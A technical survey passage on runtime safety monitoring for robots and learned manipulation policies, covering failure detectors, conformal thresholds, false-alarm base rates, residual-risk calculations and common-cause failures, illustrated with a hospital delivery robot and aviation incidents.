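Suppose the robot has left its dock and entered the isolation ward. Nothing it does afterwards can undo the entry, so a finite record is enough to prove that it violated the rule against entering. Now suppose the robot left its dock six hours ago and has been driving around ever since. It may still return, so the rule about returning remains undecided, however long the robot has been away.

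A deadline solves the problem. If the rule is "return to the dock within two hours", the monitor can report a violation once two hours pass without a return.

| Rule | Can a finite record prove a violation? | Can a finite record prove that the robot obeyed? |
|---|---|---|
| Never enter the isolation ward | Yes, when the robot enters | No, it may enter later |
| Eventually return to the dock | No, it may return later | Yes, when it returns |
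| Return to the dock within two hours | Yes, after two hours | Yes, if it returns in time |
| Keep returning to the dock forever | No | No |

The last rule is non-monitorable, because no finite record can settle it. Other rules become impossible to settle only after certain events. For example, a rule might require a robot that starts in delivery mode to deliver something eventually, and one that starts in patrol mode to keep returning to the dock forever. If the robot starts in patrol mode, the monitor can never reach a verdict. Ferrando and Cardoso suggest using such rules anyway, with a monitor that shuts down once it detects that no verdict is possible. This frees memory and computing power for other tasks, which is useful on a small robot. They illustrate the idea with a rover that inspects a nuclear facility.

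For a hospital, adding a deadline is usually the better solution, but the developer can set the deadline wrong. If two hours is too short when the elevators are busy, the monitor will raise false alarms. If the developer allows ten hours to avoid them, a lost robot may spend most of a day in a stairwell lobby before anyone receives an alarm.

The rule about the isolation ward has a different weakness, which is that its monitor can confirm a violation only once the robot is inside. To keep the robot out, an engineer has to combine the rule with prediction, as Tsai and Hariri did for their restricted zones, or check the plan for a visit to the ward before the robot starts.

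### Missions that fail silently

Sometimes a robot completes every step of its plan and nobody notices that the mission has failed. Gorostiaga, Zudaire and colleagues, in *Assumption Monitoring of Temporal Task Planning Using Stream Runtime Verification*, call this a silent mission failure. They worked with drones whose controllers come with a proof that the drone will achieve its goal if certain assumptions hold. If an assumption fails, the proof gives no reason to believe that the drone has achieved anything.

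In one of their missions, a drone searches for a missing person by photographing one zone after another. Its plan assumes that each photograph covers the whole zone. If a gust tilts the drone as it takes a photograph, the photograph may miss a corner. The controller would still record the zone as searched, and the rescuers might stop looking there.

The monitor therefore checks that the drone is close to its target point and tilts by less than about 3 degrees in either direction. It checks this from the command to take a photograph until the camera responds, because a high-resolution image can take several seconds. It also smooths the position readings so that a single noisy measurement does not raise an alarm. These limits are stricter than necessary, so the monitor will report some photographs that were good enough, since a slightly tilted photograph may still cover the zone. Photographing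 a zone twice is acceptable when searching for a missing person.

In this mission the monitor only recorded violations for people to examine after the flight, but in another it could trigger a new plan or end the mission immediately. Gorostiaga and colleagues demonstrated their approach in simulation and on a real drone carrying a Raspberry Pi Zero W, a small, inexpensive computer. Their monitoring language lets engineers calculate in advance how much memory a monitor will need, however long the flight lasts.

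## Detecting the failures of learned policies during a task

Engineers could monitor the drone's photographs because they could specify what a good one required, such as a tilt of less than about 3 degrees. They cannot write such rules for most of what a learned policy does. Suppose the delivery robot's arm has to pick up a rack of blood samples from a counter. The gripper may close too high, so that the rack tips when lifted, or it may close on nothing. The right gripper height varies from rack to rack, and nobody has a formula that defines a failing grasp in terms of joint angles or pixel values.

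Engineers therefore build failure detectors from recorded runs. A detector repeatedly calculates a score while the robot works and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Engineers can prove that the corridor robot's braking monitor is correct under its assumptions, but a failure detector gives only a statistical estimate, so they have to measure how many failures it catches and how often it raises a false alarm.

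Gupta found that speed violations are a poor indicator of whether a task is going well. He compared them with other signals by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Counting speed violations gave values between 0.41 and 0.69 for his three policies. Counting how often the commanded movement changed direction gave 0.79 to 0.93, probably because a policy that keeps reversing is making no progress. But he counted reversals over whole simulated runs, so the result does not show that counting them during a task would detect failures in time.

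### What the detectors measure

Many policies plan a run of movements, carry out the first part and then plan again, so successive plans overlap. If two plans differ where they overlap, the policy may be failing. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 detector called Sentinel, which compares the overlapping parts of many sampled plans. Sentinel also has a vision-language model answer questions about the video, which can reveal a policy that consistently follows a wrong plan.

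Their own detector compares only the plans the robot makes. Suppose the previous plan put the gripper 30, 32 and 34 centimetres from the edge of the counter at the next three moments, and the new plan puts it at 30, 29 and 28. The plans differ by 3 centimetres on average. The detector divides this by the 2 centimetres that the new plan covers, because an error matters more in a slow, precise movement, and gets a score of 1.5. If the new plan were 30, 32.1 and 34.2, the score would be only 0.02. Plans occasionally change in successful runs too, so the detector smooths the score by giving each new value a weight of one tenth. It then takes about seven scores of 1.5 in a row to raise the smoothed score from zero to 0.75, which delays the alarm.

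Plans made from the same images can also disagree. Policies such as π0 start each plan from random noise, so a detector can request several plans at once and measure how widely they scatter. FIPER, a method from 2025, combines this scatter with a measure of how unfamiliar the camera images are. Scatter can be harmless, for example when the arm can pass an obstacle equally well on either side. Sampling is also slow, so Seligmann and colleagues could only use recordings to test the methods that need 32 samples. Their own detector added 1 to 3 milliseconds to each planning step.

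A detector can also monitor the policy's features, the intermediate numbers that a neural network calculates on the way to its output. If a feature averaged 10 in the training data with a standard deviation of 2, a value of 16 is three standard deviations from the mean. The Mahalanobis distance extends this measure to many features and accounts for correlations between them. Seligmann and colleagues use it as their second signal because the features may become unusual before the arm does anything strange.

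A robot can succeed in an unfamiliar situation, as when the arm lifts a new brand of rack. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs not flagged. For OpenVLA in simulation, a detector based on Mahalanobis distance scored 67 percent on tasks it had been set up for and 51 percent on other tasks, where guessing would score 50. FAIL-Detect, a 2025 method that learns what successful runs look like, fell from 66 to 55 percent.

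Engineers who have recordings of failures can train a classifier to recognise them from the features. SAFE, another 2025 method, does this but labels every moment of a failed run as a failure, although the arm may have done everything right until it dropped the rack. Park and colleagues instead train their detector to score the most suspicious moment of each failed run higher than the most suspicious moment of any successful one. They report up to 11.7 percent better balanced accuracy than the best earlier classifier. Their method still needs failed runs, and a hospital would not want to collect them by letting its robot drop blood samples.

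Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, need only successful runs to build their detector. They fit a linear formula that uses the features of π0.5 to estimate how much of the task remains. Suppose picking up the rack takes 20 seconds on average. After 10 seconds, half of the task should remain. If the formula gives 80 percent, the robot is behind by 30 percentage points, and the detector raises an alarm if this gap exceeds its threshold. The gap also keeps growing in any run that lasts longer than average, so the detector partly measures elapsed time. It might raise an alarm just because the arm had waited for a nurse to move her hand.

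These detectors judge what has already happened or what the policy is planning. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) adds a forecast, using two trained networks. The first estimates from the camera images how likely the run is to fail, and the second predicts how the first network's features will change if the robot carries out its next movements. The detector can then score the predicted situation before the arm moves.

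The last option is a separate model that monitors the video without using the policy's features. *RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Siemens researchers built for factory robots. The model reports which phase of the task the robot is in, whether something has failed and whether the task is complete. The robot can use the phase to determine which step to repeat. A separate model is less likely to make the same mistakes as the policy, though it may still rely on the same cameras. It can also be slow. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' tests, Robometer, a video-judging model with 4 billion parameters, took 550 milliseconds per judgement, compared with 0.026 milliseconds for their linear formula.

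### Setting the threshold

A monitor with a low alarm threshold catches more failures but also interrupts more successful runs. Researchers often set the threshold using conformal prediction, which uses scores from recorded successful runs to limit the false alarm rate.

Suppose the hospital records 99 successful pick-ups and notes the highest score in each. To limit false alarms to 5 percent, it sorts these 99 numbers and uses the 95th smallest as the threshold. Now the robot makes another successful pick-up under the same conditions. Nothing distinguishes this run from the other 99, so its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five places, so the probability of a false alarm is 5 percent. In general, with *n* recorded runs and a target of α, the threshold is the score at position

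(*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

This works for any detector, however badly designed, and doesn't assume anything about how the scores are distributed. But the 5 percent false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 99 runs the hospital might have recorded. For a particular set, the rate will usually be between 1.7 and 10 percent.

The guarantee also does not cover how many failures the detector catches. A detector that scored runs at random would meet the 5 percent target but catch only 5 percent of failures. The hospital has to test a real detector on failed runs to find out how many it catches.

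Finally, the new run has to resemble the recorded ones, an assumption statisticians call exchangeability. If the hospital recorded its 99 runs in the morning and the detector reacts to evening light, the false-alarm rate in the evening could be anything. Updating the policy causes the same problem because it changes the features and therefore the scores.

### How many failures the detectors catch

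Liu and colleagues compared several detectors on LIBERO-10, one of the four groups of tasks in LIBERO. They averaged the results over false-alarm targets from 5 to 25 percent. The "first alarm" columns give the average point in a failed run at which the alarm came, counting a missed failure as 100 percent:

| Detector | OpenVLA: balanced accuracy | OpenVLA: first alarm | π0: balanced accuracy | π0: first alarm |
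|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel's plan comparison | not tested | not tested | 57.8% | 24% |
| FAIL-Detect | 53.1% | 81% | 86.2% | 45% |
| FIPER | 80.8% | 81% | 86.6% | 52% |
| SAFE (simpler version) | 68.7% | 64% | 86.9% | 38% |
| ReAP | 77.0% | 33% | 86.5% | 40% |

An early alarm is of little use if it is inaccurate. Of the detectors in the table, Sentinel's plan comparison was the earliest for π0, but it was only slightly better than guessing. ReAP warned much earlier than the others for OpenVLA but had no clear advantage for π0. Its forecast also contributed less than one would expect from its design. For π0, the forecasting part alone was about as accurate and as early as the part that judges the present image. The alarms came earlier when both parts were used, which gives the detector two chances to react.

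Bhardwaj and colleagues measured more directly how much time an alarm leaves. They ran π0.5 on six simulated tasks, with 300 successful and 300 failed runs, and allowed false alarms in 5 percent of successful runs. These are the shares of failures that each detector had caught at four points in the run:

| Detector | 25% of the run | 50% | 75% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress formula | 0% | 19% | 54% | 64% |
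| SAFE (simpler version) | 0% | 8% | 41% | 77% |
| SAFE (version with memory) | 11% | 37% | 59% | 72% |
| Robometer, used as supplied | 1% | 8% | 21% | 33% |
| Robometer, trained on these tasks | 0% | 34% | 62% | 72% |

By the halfway point, even the best detector had missed 63 percent of the failures. Some of those runs may not have gone wrong yet, so a perfect detector might not have caught them all either. But roughly a quarter or more were still undetected at the end, when the failure was complete.

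Results on real robots are less consistent. Bhardwaj and colleagues also used a Franka arm, with 20 runs of each of six tasks. When used to detect whether the robot had already failed at a given moment, their progress formula had an AUROC of 0.87 for stacking blocks but 0.26 for pouring coffee beans. They suggest that spilled beans are too small in the image to change the features much. Yet in a second experiment, on tasks the formula had not been trained on, its AUROC for pouring was 0.84. With only ten failures per task, such figures can change a lot from one experiment to the next.

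Seligmann and colleagues tested their combined detector on six real tasks with two policies, π0.5 and the smaller X-VLA, using about 80 runs per task and policy. They aimed for false alarms in 5 percent of successful runs:

| Task | X-VLA: failures caught | X-VLA: false alarms | π0.5: failures caught | π0.5: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks (high precision) | 52% | 0% | 82% | 14% |
| Stack T (high precision) | 89% | 0% | 66% | 0% |
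| Drawer (several stages) | 96% | 7% | 69% | 33% |
| Kitchen (several stages) | 100% | 14% | 89% | 12% |
| Mixer (depends on the instruction) | 92% | 17% | 33% | 0% |

The researchers list identical figures for both policies on the sixth task, with cups, which is probably a copying error. Some of the other percentages come from very few runs. For X-VLA on Stack T, the researchers had only about one successful run left for testing after setting others aside to choose the threshold, so the zero false alarms there mean little.

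The false-alarm rates are high partly because the detector combines two signals, each allowed a 5 percent rate, so together they can reach 10 percent. Another reason is that the researchers set the thresholds from only 20 successful runs. With 20 runs, the conformal rule sets the threshold at the highest score, so one run with an unusually high score can make the detector miss most failures. On the blocks task with π0.5, the feature distance alone caught only 3 percent of failures.

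Different signals catch different failures. On the mixer task with π0.5, the combined detector caught a third of the failures, while FIPER's measure of scatter caught 77 percent with 1 percent false alarms. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that their detector can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction, because both the robot's features and its plans may look normal. One example would be an arm that neatly picks up the wrong patient's samples. A video model could detect this error, but only if its input specified which rack the nurse had asked for.

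RoboMonitor has some of the most practical results, because Ajith and colleagues let it trigger recoveries. The complete system finished 39 of 40 simulated trials of sorting a toolbox and 35 of 40 real trials of packing reels, and they saw no false recoveries. Forty trials without a false recovery are consistent with a false-recovery rate of up to about 7 percent, and the totals do not show how many trials would have succeeded without the monitor. Increasing the number of labelled runs from 52 to 100 raised the model's average precision from 46 to 72 percent. Average precision is roughly the share of failure alarms that were real, averaged over possible thresholds.

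Some published detection scores may also be too high. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on 262 simulated failures, all of which ended at the 220-step time limit. Successful runs ended sooner, so a detector that only counted steps separated the two groups perfectly. Another detector, which raises an alarm when the arm has not moved for a while, had an AUROC of 0.979 over whole runs but 0.637 over the early part of each run. False alarms can exceed the intended rate when the tasks change. In the same study, a detector modelled on SAFE, with a threshold chosen for 5 percent false alarms, raised them in 26.5 percent of successful runs on held-out data.

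### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose the hospital's arm performs 10,000 pick-ups and 1 percent of them fail. Suppose also that the detector catches 90 percent of the failures and raises a false alarm in 5 percent of the successful pick-ups. These rates are better than most of the results above.

| | Runs | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 100 | 90 |
| Successful | 9,900 | 495 |
| Total | 10,000 | 585 |

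Only 90 of the 585 alarms, about 15 percent, are real, so a nurse who answers them may reasonably stop hurrying.

This is easy to overlook because researchers test detectors on policies that fail often. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' tests, half of the runs were failures. At that rate, 95 percent of the same detector's alarms would be real, because there are fewer successful runs in which it could raise a false alarm. For the same reason, each alarm is less likely to be real when the policy is better. If the supplier reduced the arm's failure rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, fewer than 2 percent of the alarms would be real.

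For half of the alarms to be real when 1 percent of runs fail, the detector could raise only 90 false alarms in 9,900 successful runs, or about 0.9 percent. The conformal rule needs at least 109 successful runs to set such a threshold, and many more to set it reliably. With the higher threshold, the detector would also catch fewer failures, so the hospital might have to choose between having alarms that staff believe and catching enough failures for the detector to be useful.

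### Whether to act on an alarm

Even a correct alarm is useful only if something can still be done. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested this by saving the complete state of a simulated robot every few steps and restarting it several times from each saved state. The robot either continued as before or followed a fixed recovery script: pause, release any held object, draw back and try again. They ran more than 128,000 restarts with two policies, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5.

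OpenVLA-OFT failed 66 times in the main test. Only 14 of those failures had a saved state from which simply continuing gave at least an even chance of success. Allowing the recovery script raised this number to 34. In the other 32, neither option would have given an even chance at any point, so even a perfect detector could not have rescued them with this script. Where continuing could still work, the last opportunity typically came at step 44 of 220, but the detector that watches for a lack of movement raised its alarms at step 133 on average.

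A different recovery method might save more runs, but recovery can also do harm. In another test, the researchers added noise to the robot's movements. At some point in 51 of the 87 failures, the robot would have had an even chance of success if it had continued, but running the recovery script would have given it that chance in only 41. The value of an alarm therefore depends on what the robot does next, and a script that helps one policy may be wrong for another.

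An alarm can still save time if the robot stops a hopeless run early, resets and starts again. The disadvantage is that each false alarm throws away a run that would have succeeded. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculate the false-alarm rate at which these effects cancel out. In simplified form, it is

break-even rate = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × *d* × *S* / *W*

where *p* is the share of runs that fail, *d* is the share of failures detected, *S* is the average time saved by stopping a failed run early, and *W* is the average cost of a false alarm. They measure both costs in resets and assume that a typical successful run costs a tenth of a reset.

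When OpenVLA-OFT was paired with the detector that watches for lack of movement, 13.7 percent of runs failed and the detector caught 87.9 percent of those failures. Stopping at step 133 instead of 220 saved the equivalent of about 0.09 resets. A false alarm added about 1.24, because the robot had to reset and try again. The break-even false-alarm rate is therefore 0.159 × 0.879 × 0.09 / 1.24, or about 1 percent, where 0.159 is the ratio of failed to successful runs. The researchers had aimed for 5 percent, and the actual rate was 7.25 percent. As a result, acting on the alarms increased the average effort per completed task, measured in resets, by about 28 percent compared with ignoring them. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would break even at only about 3 percent false alarms.

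None of the detectors clearly reduced costs in the two main tests. A rule that used no sensors and stopped every run at step 168 did better than the detector in this example, and cost about the same as never intervening. Using the recovery script instead of a reset made false alarms much less costly and cut the extra cost to between a third and a thirteenth of what it was with a reset, but still did not produce a clear saving. The detector modelled on SAFE reduced costs in three of six tests with noise added to the robot's movements. Its largest saving came where 34 percent of runs failed, which is consistent with the formula, since a larger *p* raises the break-even rate.

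These results are strong evidence against choosing a detector by its detection score alone, but weaker evidence about robots that can cause damage. Every failure in the study was a robot running out of time in a simulator, where nothing could break and nobody could get hurt, so stopping early could only save time. In the hospital, a dropped rack might mean taking blood from several patients again.

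If a nurse spends two minutes on each of the 585 alarms, she spends 1,170 minutes in total, or 13 minutes for each of the 90 real failures. If the arm has only failed to grip the rack, and she could have picked it up herself in a few seconds, the detector wastes her time. If half of the real alarms come early enough to prevent a broken rack, she spends 26 minutes for each one prevented, which is probably less than repeating the blood draws would take.

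## How much risk a monitor removes

A nurse can work out how many minutes an arm's alarms cost her, but the hospital also has to know how much danger is left once a monitor is in place. Engineers already use safety monitors in aircraft, railways and nuclear power plants, as *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) points out. The argument for putting one on a robot is that it compensates for faults in a planner or policy that nobody can verify. This argument has five premises:

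1. The monitor is simple enough to verify.
2. It checks the right condition.
3. It acts in time.
4. The fallback works.
5. The monitor does not fail together with the component it checks.

The corridor robot's braking monitor satisfies the first premise because it is a single inequality, but other monitors may not. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, asks whether engineers can define a monitor and a fallback that are easier to verify than the learned component. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) allows machine learning in a monitor's sensor but not in its guards, the parts that decide whether to intervene, because machine learning might make them unverifiable. The learned failure detectors in the previous section do not satisfy the first premise.

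### From coverage to remaining risk

If a robot without a monitor has dangerous failures at a rate λ, the rate with a monitor is

remaining rate = λ × (1 − *c*·*r*)

Here *c* is the coverage, the share of dangerous failures that the monitor detects early enough to act on, and *r* is the chance that the fallback then prevents the harm. Suppose the delivery robot's planner would cause one dangerous failure in 1,000 hours. If *c* and *r* are both 0.99, the monitor and the fallback together prevent 98 percent of these failures, and the remaining rate is about 2 × 10<sup>−5</sup> per hour.

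| *c*·*r* | Remaining rate per hour | 100 robots, day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no monitor) | 10<sup>−3</sup> | 876 dangerous failures a year |
| 0.9 | 10<sup>−4</sup> | 88 a year |
| 0.98 | 2 × 10<sup>−5</sup> | 17 a year |
| 0.9999 | 10<sup>−7</sup> | one in 11 years |

A fiftyfold improvement is well worth having, but 17 dangerous failures a year may still be too many. To reach 10<sup>−7</sup>, *c* and *r* would each have to be about 0.99995.

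Testing cannot easily show that they are this high. By the 3/*p* rule, the hospital would have to see the monitor and the fallback handle 30,000 dangerous failures in a row. A planner that fails once in 1,000 hours would take 30 million hours to produce that many. The hospital would need just as long to demonstrate a rate of 10<sup>−7</sup> by testing the whole robot while ignoring its monitor. Injecting faults in a simulator is much quicker, but the injected faults may be easier to catch than real ones.

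In experiments, *c*·*r* has sometimes been much lower than 0.98. SOTER's simulated drone patrol had 109 avoided potential failures and 34 crashes, so its *c*·*r* was at most about 0.76. Tsai and Hariri's best mission monitor reduced the share of failed missions from 56 to 27 percent, a *c*·*r* of about 0.52. These were research prototypes, but a supplier who assumes 0.99 should still have to explain where the number comes from.

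The formula also leaves out the harm that the monitor itself causes. If it intervenes needlessly *f* times per hour, and each needless intervention has a chance *q* of hurting somebody, the total rate of harm is

λ × (1 − *c*·*r*) + *f*·*q*

Suppose the delivery robot brakes hard needlessly four times an hour, and one such stop in 100,000 injures a person walking behind it. This adds 4 × 10<sup>−5</sup> per hour to the risk, twice as much as the failures that get past the monitor. The total of 6 × 10<sup>−5</sup> is still far below 10<sup>−3</sup>. If the supplier then makes the monitor more sensitive, raising its coverage to 0.999 but doubling the number of needless stops, the risk from failures that get past the monitor falls to 1.1 × 10<sup>−5</sup>. The risk from needless stops rises to 8 × 10<sup>−5</sup>, which increases the total to 9.1 × 10<sup>−5</sup>.

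### Weighing failures by their consequences

Coverage counts every dangerous failure equally. A perception network that overlooks a person directly ahead has made a worse mistake than one that overlooks somebody at the far side of the corridor, and a monitor could catch most of the mistakes while missing the worst ones. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that allow for this. They give every situation a score for safety and another for progress with the mission, and average the differences over many situations:

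- Safety gain is the safety score with the monitor minus the score without it.
- Residual hazard is the safety score with perfect perception minus the score with the monitor.
- Availability cost is the mission score without the monitor minus the score with it.

Suppose the delivery robot's camera network fails to detect a person in 20 of 1,000 recorded scenes. The monitor catches 15 of these mistakes, removing three quarters of the hazard, but it misses the other 5 and stops the robot needlessly in 50 other scenes. If each uncaught mistake and each needless stop counts as a one-point loss, the safety gain per scene is 0.015, the residual hazard is 0.005 and the availability cost is 0.05.

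Now suppose that the 15 people in the scenes the monitor caught were well out of the robot's way, so that overlooking each one loses only a tenth of a point, while the other 5 were directly ahead. The safety gain drops to 0.0015 and the residual hazard stays at 0.005. The monitor still has 75 percent coverage, but it now removes only 23 percent of the hazard.

The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the hazard of the unmonitored network, so a supplier who publishes only the gain leaves out how much hazard remains. The gain is negative if needless interventions do more harm than the monitor prevents.

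These scores are hard to calculate because the consequences of a mistake depend on what everybody does next. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), Guerin and colleagues describe one solution, which is to run the same simulated scenarios with and without the monitor, then count the critical mistakes it prevented and the times it intervened unnecessarily. They warn that the results apply only to the network and conditions tested.

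### Checking the right condition

A monitor can work exactly as designed and still fail to protect anyone if it checks the wrong condition. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) describe two such cases from aviation in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*.

In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because their fuel tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the pumping of fuel between tanks, and the healthier one was supposed to be in control at any time. The one that was in control had a fault that kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device measured the fuel levels and could warn of a low tank, but the aircraft's warning computer discarded its warnings unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers did this to avoid false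 alarms, because the device had less information than the fuel computers. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

The second case is the reverse. In May 1997, an Airbus A300 stalled several times in a row. One of its monitors checked for faulty data and treated any reported roll rate above 40 degrees per second as implausible. When the aircraft really did roll that fast, the monitor reset part of the electronics, and the pilots' main instruments went blank for a while as they struggled to recover.

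Littlewood and Rushby recommend that a monitor check a condition taken from the system's safety case, the structured argument that the system is acceptably safe, rather than from one component's requirements. On the A340, they would have monitored how fuel was distributed among the tanks. This could have raised an alarm early in the flight, and they think it would seldom have raised a false one. On the delivery robot, a monitor that checks whether the fire door can close would avoid the domain model's mistake, which a monitor that checks whether each crossing takes seven seconds would inherit.

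A monitor for learned perception can check at least three things. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The monitor can check whether the aircraft is in conditions the system was meant for, whether the image resembles the training data, or whether the network is likely to be wrong about this image. The third check matters most for safety, and the first two are only substitutes for it. A network may cope with an unfamiliar image and fail on a familiar one, so a monitor that detects every unfamiliar image could still have poor coverage.

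### A monitor that may be perfect

Measured coverage is a weak basis for a claim like 10<sup>−7</sup>, but engineers may instead be able to argue that a simple monitor has no dangerous faults.

The idea came out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, in the early 1990s. Its main protection system runs about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to credibly claim that they contain no faults, so the system was required to fail at most once in 1,000 demands. A much simpler, hard-wired second system can also shut the reactor down. An engineer could plausibly claim that the second system has no design faults, though no regulator would accept this as certain. Littlewood and Rushby worked out how to combine the two claims.

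Suppose that 1 percent of the delivery robot's trips go through a busy corridor. The planner makes a dangerous mistake on a tenth of these trips and on no others, so it fails on one trip in 1,000. An ordinary monitor also gives the wrong answer on one trip in 1,000. If the two failed independently, they would fail together on one trip in a million. But if the monitor's mistakes also all occur in the busy corridor, it is wrong on a tenth of those trips. The two then fail together on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of all trips, or one in 10,000, which is 100 times as often. Knight and Leveson's 27 programs failed together more often than expected for much the same reason.

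Now suppose the engineers estimate something different, the probability that the monitor has any dangerous fault, and put it at 1 percent. There are two cases. If the monitor has no such fault, it catches every dangerous mistake, in the busy corridor too. If it does have one, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, that it misses every mistake the planner makes. The probability of a dangerous failure on a trip is therefore at most

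0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 10<sup>−3</sup> = 10<sup>−5</sup>

In general, the system's failure probability is at most *p*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>B</sub>, where *p*<sub>A</sub> is the probability that the main component fails and *p*<sub>B</sub> is the probability that the monitor is imperfect.

The calculation doesn't need to assume that the planner and the monitor fail independently. Whether the monitor has a fault is the same on every trip, so it doesn't help predict whether the planner will fail on a particular trip. The dependence came in through the monitor's failure rate in the busy corridor, which the calculation never uses.

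Littlewood and Rushby derive the same bound for a component that runs continuously, with a failure rate in place of *p*<sub>A</sub>. They suggest that values of *p*<sub>B</sub> between 10<sup>−2</sup> and 10<sup>−4</sup> are credible for a simple, thoroughly verified program. If a planner fails once in 1,000 hours, only the most optimistic value, 10<sup>−4</sup>, would bring the rate down to 10<sup>−7</sup> per hour. By similar logic, aviation guidelines suggest that a system needing the highest level of assurance, Level A, can consist of a Level C main component and a Level A monitor.

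Estimating the probability that a monitor is perfect also helps in assessing long periods of service. With the flat prior from Littlewood and Strigini, 1,000 hours without failure gave only a 9 percent chance of another 10,000 hours without failure. An observer who is 99 percent sure that a monitor is perfect can be at least 99 percent sure that it will never miss a failure, however long it runs. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection* gives the need to assess the chance of a whole lifetime without failure as one reason to estimate the probability of perfection.

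The result has several conditions:

- "Perfect" means that the monitor will never miss a dangerous failure in service. A proof that it meets its written specification is good evidence, but the specification may be wrong.
- One miss disproves perfection. Littlewood and Rushby say that if a fault turns up during the final assessment, engineers have to replace the whole monitor. The detectors for learned policies miss failures regularly, so for them *p*<sub>B</sub> is 1 and the bound gives no credit at all.
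- The two components must share very little, because the bound covers only faults that belong to one or the other.
- The engineers' doubts about the two components must not be connected. If they see the planner fail because its developers misunderstood the building, they should also worry that the monitor's developers did.

To account for shared parts and linked doubts about the two components, Littlewood and Rushby add a term *C* for causes that would defeat both. In their example, *C* is 10<sup>−5</sup>, *p*<sub>A</sub> is 10<sup>−3</sup> and *p*<sub>B</sub> is 10<sup>−2</sup>, so the total is about 2 × 10<sup>−5</sup>. A monitor with a *p*<sub>B</sub> of 10<sup>−4</sup> would lower the total only to 1.01 × 10<sup>−5</sup>, because *C* would make up nearly all of it. British nuclear assessors recommend not claiming less than 10<sup>−5</sup> for common causes, whatever the evidence. Littlewood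 and Rushby think a well-designed monitor may justify a smaller value because it is so different from the component it checks.

The bound also averages over two different situations. If a supplier sells the same monitor to every hospital, either every copy has the fault or none does. With *p*<sub>B</sub> at 1 percent, there is a 99 percent chance that no planner failure gets past the monitor anywhere, and a 1 percent chance that the robots could be about as dangerous as if they had no monitor. A single hospital might accept this risk more readily than a national regulator, which would be responsible for all the robots.

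Finally, the bound does not cover needless interventions. Littlewood and Rushby derive a similar product for these, multiplying the rate at which an imperfect monitor raises false alarms by the probability that the monitor is imperfect. This works for a monitor that should never raise a false alarm, but the delivery robot's braking monitor is cautious by design and will brake needlessly even if its program has no faults.

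### When the monitor misses the same obstacle

The most serious objection to monitors concerns the fifth premise. The braking rule depends on the free distance ahead. If the monitor gets that distance from the same perception software as the planner, both will miss any obstacle the software fails to detect. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because one cause disables both the component and its protection.

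Common causes limit how much risk any monitor can remove. Suppose that a tenth of the delivery robot's dangerous failures begin with an obstacle that the shared perception misses. Coverage then cannot exceed 90 percent, and the remaining rate of dangerous failures is at least 10<sup>−4</sup> per hour, even if the monitor is proved perfect in every other respect.

Airbus aircraft use differently written flight control programs, and Littlewood and Rushby know of no critical failure where this kind of diversity was in place. But in October 2008 an A330 had an accident near Learmonth, Australia. Littlewood and Rushby attribute it to software that used a poor method of removing false spikes from the data on the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. That software had no differently written backup.

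The obvious remedy is to give the monitor its own sensors. Cofer describes an aircraft that taxis along a runway using a neural network to estimate its distance from the centre line from camera images. Three monitors make the same estimate with conventional algorithms. One uses GPS, another detects the painted line in camera images, and the third adds up measured accelerations. The system uses whichever estimate it rates as most certain. To provoke failures, Cofer's team trained the network only on morning images and ran it at 4 p.m., and a monitor intervened to keep the aircraft safe. Cofer does not report how often such interventions succeed.

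Even these monitors partly depend on one another. The camera-based estimate occasionally resets the GPS position, and the acceleration-based one starts from whichever of the other two is better. A badly painted line could therefore mislead all three. More generally, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that duplicate parts may share software, calibration, communication links or a power supply.

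A robot can also compare the outputs of its perception modules with each other. If the laser software reports an empty corridor and the camera software reports a person in it, one of them must be wrong. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020) develops this idea and calculates an upper limit on the number of faulty modules that such comparisons can detect. The limit exists because no comparison can reveal a person whom every module misses.

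### Perception Simplex and Synergistic Simplex

Perception Simplex applies the Simplex architecture to perception itself. A neural network drives the car, while a separate safety layer looks for obstacles in the laser data with a conventional geometric algorithm. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, explain that engineers can calculate which obstacles this algorithm is certain to detect. An obstacle at distance *x* qualifies if its height *y* satisfies

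*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*

where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm. Suppose that *k* is 0.05 and *b* is 0.1 metres for the delivery robot. It is then certain to detect a box 20 centimetres tall from 2 metres away, which is enough, because it needs 1.31 metres to stop from 2 metres per second. A box 15 centimetres tall is certain to show up only within 1 metre. To stop in time for that one, the robot must not exceed about 1.7 metres per second.

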